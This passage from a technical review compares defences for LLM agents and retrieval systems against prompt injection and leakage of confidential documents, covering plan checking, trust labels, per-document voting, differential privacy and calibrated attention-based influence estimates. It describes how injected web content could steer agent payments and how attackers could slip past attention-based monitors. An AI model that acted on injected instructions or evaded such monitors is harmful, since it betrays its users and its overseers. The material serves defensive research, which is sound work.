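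SPA writes a complete plan, including branches and loops, and checks every flow of data in it before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the task ends, because an attacker could exploit the feedback from repeated attempts. SPA also keeps labels on anything it saves. If the agent stores an invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay on Tuesday, the planner receives a description of the saved item but not its contents, and the account number is still labeled untrusted. The label remains after the original page has left the prompt, when an ablation would fail.

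With these checks, attacks succeeded in none of the AgentDojo tests and in 0.2% of tests in an extended version where tasks continue over several requests. The checks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended one. The rejected plans were mostly ones that used outside data in a sensitive action, which many legitimate tasks require.

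#### Ways out of a block: APPA

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict labels and examines what an agent can do after a refusal. It proves that reading more data never helps when an action is refused for insufficient trust or unauthorized recipients, since each new document can only make the label stricter. The action can then proceed only if something outside the model intervenes, such as a person or fixed rule authorizing that exact call, or approved software removing the secret parts. An authorization covers one call and leaves the labels unchanged, so an attacker can't reuse it.

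APPA can also prevent the problem by sending a temporary copy of the agent to read a risky document. The copy takes on the strict label and returns only an answer in a permitted format, while the main agent keeps its old label. A compromised copy can still return a false answer in the right format. For example, if the format allows any number between 1 and 90, an operator who treats "30" as trusted because it is in that range is trusting whoever wrote the document.

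APPA's check also includes the label of the data that a tool is about to read. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A monitor that checked only the agent's label before the call would allow the email and detect the confidential data only afterward.

In 1,320 protected test runs, Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks, and the agents completed 64% to 91% of their tasks, depending on the test. If the attacks had been a random sample, this result would put their success rate below about 0.23%. The proof that the model can't authorize its own actions, whatever text it reads, is stronger evidence, but it assumes that the labels, tool descriptions and approval rules are correct.

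### Answering from each document separately

Strict labeling marks an answer as untrusted if even one untrusted page was in the prompt. But when many sources agree, one bad page shouldn't change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a guarantee with a method called RobustRAG. The model answers from each document separately, and a program combines the answers.

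With multiple-choice questions, the program can count votes. Suppose nine clean documents give six votes for 30 days, two for 60 and one abstention. An attacker who adds one document can raise the count for 60 to three, which isn't enough to win. In general, $k'$ malicious documents can't change the winning answer if it leads by more than $k'$ votes among the clean documents. An operator who sees only the final count can't tell which votes are clean. The malicious documents may have supplied $k'$ of the winner's votes and displaced $k'$ votes for the runner-up, so the visible lead has to exceed $2k'$ for the operator to be sure of the winner.

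Free-text answers are harder to count, so RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords alone. One document can add at most one to any keyword's count. To certify a test question, Xiang and colleagues find the keywords whose counts are close enough to the threshold that an attacker could decide whether they are kept. They then generate the final answer for every combination of those keywords and check that all the answers are correct. They treat the question as uncertified if there are more than 15 such keywords. For longer texts, another version adds up the next-token probabilities from the separate documents. When the two highest totals are close, it uses the token that the model would choose without documents.

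Most of the tests assumed one malicious passage among ten. On one question-answering dataset, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could certify that no attack within that limit would make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knew everything about the system. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%, well below the worst case.

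The method needs more good documents than bad ones. It also fails when the answer has to be pieced together from several documents, because a model that reads only "the travel agency's standard period" can't supply the deadline. Grouping documents helps, but one malicious document can then corrupt its whole group's answer. The guarantee covers whether an answer is correct, but doesn't limit what it reveals about a secret document.

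### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, the standard behind the context-influence measure, can also protect the documents directly, usually by adding noise. A common version allows rare exceptions through a small extra term, $\delta$. For all collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one document and every set of outputs $E$, a system $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

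Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, so the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7. If an answer has a 10% probability without the memo, its probability with the memo must be between 3.7% and 27%. A reader who thought it equally likely that the memo was or wasn't in the collection can be at most 73% sure either way after seeing the answer.

The limit applies to helpful influence too. A handbook that raises the probability of the correct deadline from 5% to 95% multiplies it by 19. If the system protected the handbook with $\varepsilon = 1$, the probability could rise only to about 14%.

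#### Many tokens, documents and questions

Privacy losses add up across tokens. If the system releases each token with $\varepsilon = 1$, the simplest calculation gives a total of 100 for a 100-token answer, and $e^{100}$ has 44 digits. To keep the total at 1, each token would be limited to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Flemings and colleagues add up their measured influence over tokens in the same way. More careful accounting gives a lower total for a long series of small losses.

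The limit also weakens when several documents contain the same secret. With $\varepsilon = 1$ for each document, three memos about the office closure can together change an answer's probability by up to a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that in organizations where people collaborate, nobody may know how many documents repeat a piece of information, and removing duplicates eliminates only some of the repetition.

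Privacy loss also adds up over repeated questions. Ten questions at $\varepsilon = 1$ give a total of 10 by simple addition, or a factor of about 22,000 ($e^{10}$). *Private-RAG* (2025) therefore sets one budget for a series of questions and stops the system before it exceeds that budget. After that, the system can no longer use the sensitive documents to answer questions.

#### A private version of the vote

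Adding noise at every token quickly ruins the text. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and two colleagues, 2026) avoids this by making only the choice of keywords private. As in RobustRAG, the model answers from each document separately and a program counts the words. The program then looks for a large gap in the ranking, for example between the fifth and sixth most common words. Changing one document can alter the gap by at most 2, so if the gap is larger than that, the same five words would stay on top. The program adds noise to this test. If the test passes, the model gets the words and writes an answer; otherwise, it answers without any documents.

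The method worked best with about 80 documents per question. The table shows how well a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, answered 100 general questions. F1 scores here range from 0 to 100.

| Privacy setting | Limit on one document's effect | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No documents ($\varepsilon = 0$) | None | 21.7 |
| $\varepsilon = 2$ | Factor of 7.4 | 22.6 |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | Factor of about 3,000 | 25.2 |

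At $\varepsilon = 1$, the documents generally gave no improvement. The gain at $\varepsilon = 2$ was less than one point on 100 questions, which could easily be chance, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ the formal limit is very loose. These results suggest that differential privacy suits questions that many documents answer in the same way. It can't deliver a fact that appears in only one document, because it is designed to hide each document's contribution.

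### Calibrated error rates

*Sightline*, from November 2026, still estimates which inputs an output used, but it sets the cutoff so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen limit. The inputs are placeholders, the slots in a prompt template that a program fills with a user's question, a retrieved document or other data.

1. An open model processes the recorded prompt and output once, and the software records how strongly the output attends to each placeholder in every attention head.
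2. A regression, trained on labeled examples, turns those attention values into one score per placeholder.
3. From each of about 1,000 families of software projects (a project and its copies), the researchers draw one placeholder that the output really used, and note its score.
4. They sort the scores. For a limit of 1%, the cutoff is the tenth lowest.
5. In new projects, the system drops the label of any placeholder that scores below the cutoff.

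The argument for the cutoff doesn't depend on how good the scores are. If a new project resembles the 1,000 old ones, the score of a placeholder drawn from it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it falls below the cutoff is at most 10/1,001. With poor scores, this limit would still hold, but the cutoff would drop very few labels.

The data came from 2,103 families of open-source projects. The researchers couldn't run the original applications, so a language model filled the placeholders with plausible values. Three frontier models then judged by majority vote which placeholders each output had used. With the limit at 1%, Sightline dropped 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, and missed about 1% of real uses. The best competing method dropped 22% to 38%. Sightline also handled repeated content well, which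 leave-one-out can't do.

The guarantee is an average over projects and possible calibration samples, so it may not hold for a particular document or kind of question. In one analysis with the limit at 5%, Sightline missed 10% of real uses in the fifth of cases where the model was most confident. Setting separate cutoffs for different confidence levels corrected this. The guarantee also covers only uses that are visible in the output, such as copied text or a decision, so a memo that only shifted the wording would not count.

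The most important condition is that new cases resemble the calibration data, and an attacker can make sure they don't. The researchers prove that a model can give almost no attention to a placeholder whose content decides the output, so no cutoff on attention can rule out every such case. In a test on AgentDojo with the limit at 5%, Sightline removed half of the label creep, and a policy that relied on its labels blocked all 34 attack calls. With only 34 calls, the true miss rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 8%, and the attackers weren't trying to fool Sightline.

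### The travel-claims answer under each design

The manager wants to send the deadline to the whole team and have an agent submit a claim. The handbook is trusted and public, the web page is untrusted, and the closure memo is confidential.

| Design | Deadline for the team | Agent's claim | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before retrieval | "30 days", from the handbook | Can proceed if the agent also excludes untrusted documents | Wrong permissions or labels |
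| Pass on every label | Only the manager may read the answer | Blocked until someone approves it or the agent works without the other documents | Inferences from which actions the agent takes |
| Separate answers | No guarantee, since one page can cancel out the handbook | The method doesn't cover actions | Secrecy |
| Differential privacy | Probably the model's own guess, since three documents are too few | The method doesn't cover actions | Leakage up to the limit |
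| Calibrated estimate | Probably "30 days" in the original words | Probably proceeds | About 1% of needed labels on average, and any attacker who adapts |

Filtering gives the best result here because the handbook contains the whole answer. If the memo set a 14-day deadline for the closing office, filtering would give the team the general rule and leave out the exception. Passing on every label would let the manager learn about the exception but not share it. The calibrated system would usually detect that the answer depended on the memo, but when it didn't, it would send the secret to the team.

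### Where an influence estimate can be added

A wrong estimate can't break a guarantee if the system uses it only to choose among options that are already safe. For example, the system can filter documents by permission first, then use influence scores to rank the permitted ones or decide which to cite. A wrong score may make the answer worse, but it can't admit a forbidden document.

An estimate can also add restrictions to a system with strict labels. If the labels allow a payment but an untrusted-looking passage seems to have strongly influenced the output, the system can require confirmation. A low score should leave the labels' decision unchanged. However, an attacker can trigger the extra check to obstruct work. And if the estimate is computed from secret documents, outsiders who see that an action was blocked may learn something about those documents.

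When the checks block an attempt, the estimate can be used to choose which document to leave out before the agent tries again. The new attempt goes through the same checks, so a bad choice only wastes time. If a person has to approve the release, they can use the scores to decide which sources to examine first. Wutschitz and colleagues propose showing people the sources behind a generated email before they share it, since the recipient may not have access to all of them. The person should see every source in the prompt, because someone shown only the high-scoring ones will miss any that the method scored too low.

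Replacing APPA's labels with Sightline's, however, would mean that APPA's proof no longer covered the documents Sightline dropped. Kravchenko and colleagues write that APPA could use less restrictive labels from another method if that method were sound, meaning that it never dropped a label the output needed. Sightline doesn't meet that condition, given its average miss rate.

Measuring influence can also show that a privacy system is faulty. If a system is supposed to guarantee $\varepsilon = 1$ with $\delta = 0$, but removing one document changes the log-probability of some answer by 3, the guarantee does not hold. Finding only small changes in the tested answers would not prove that it holds.
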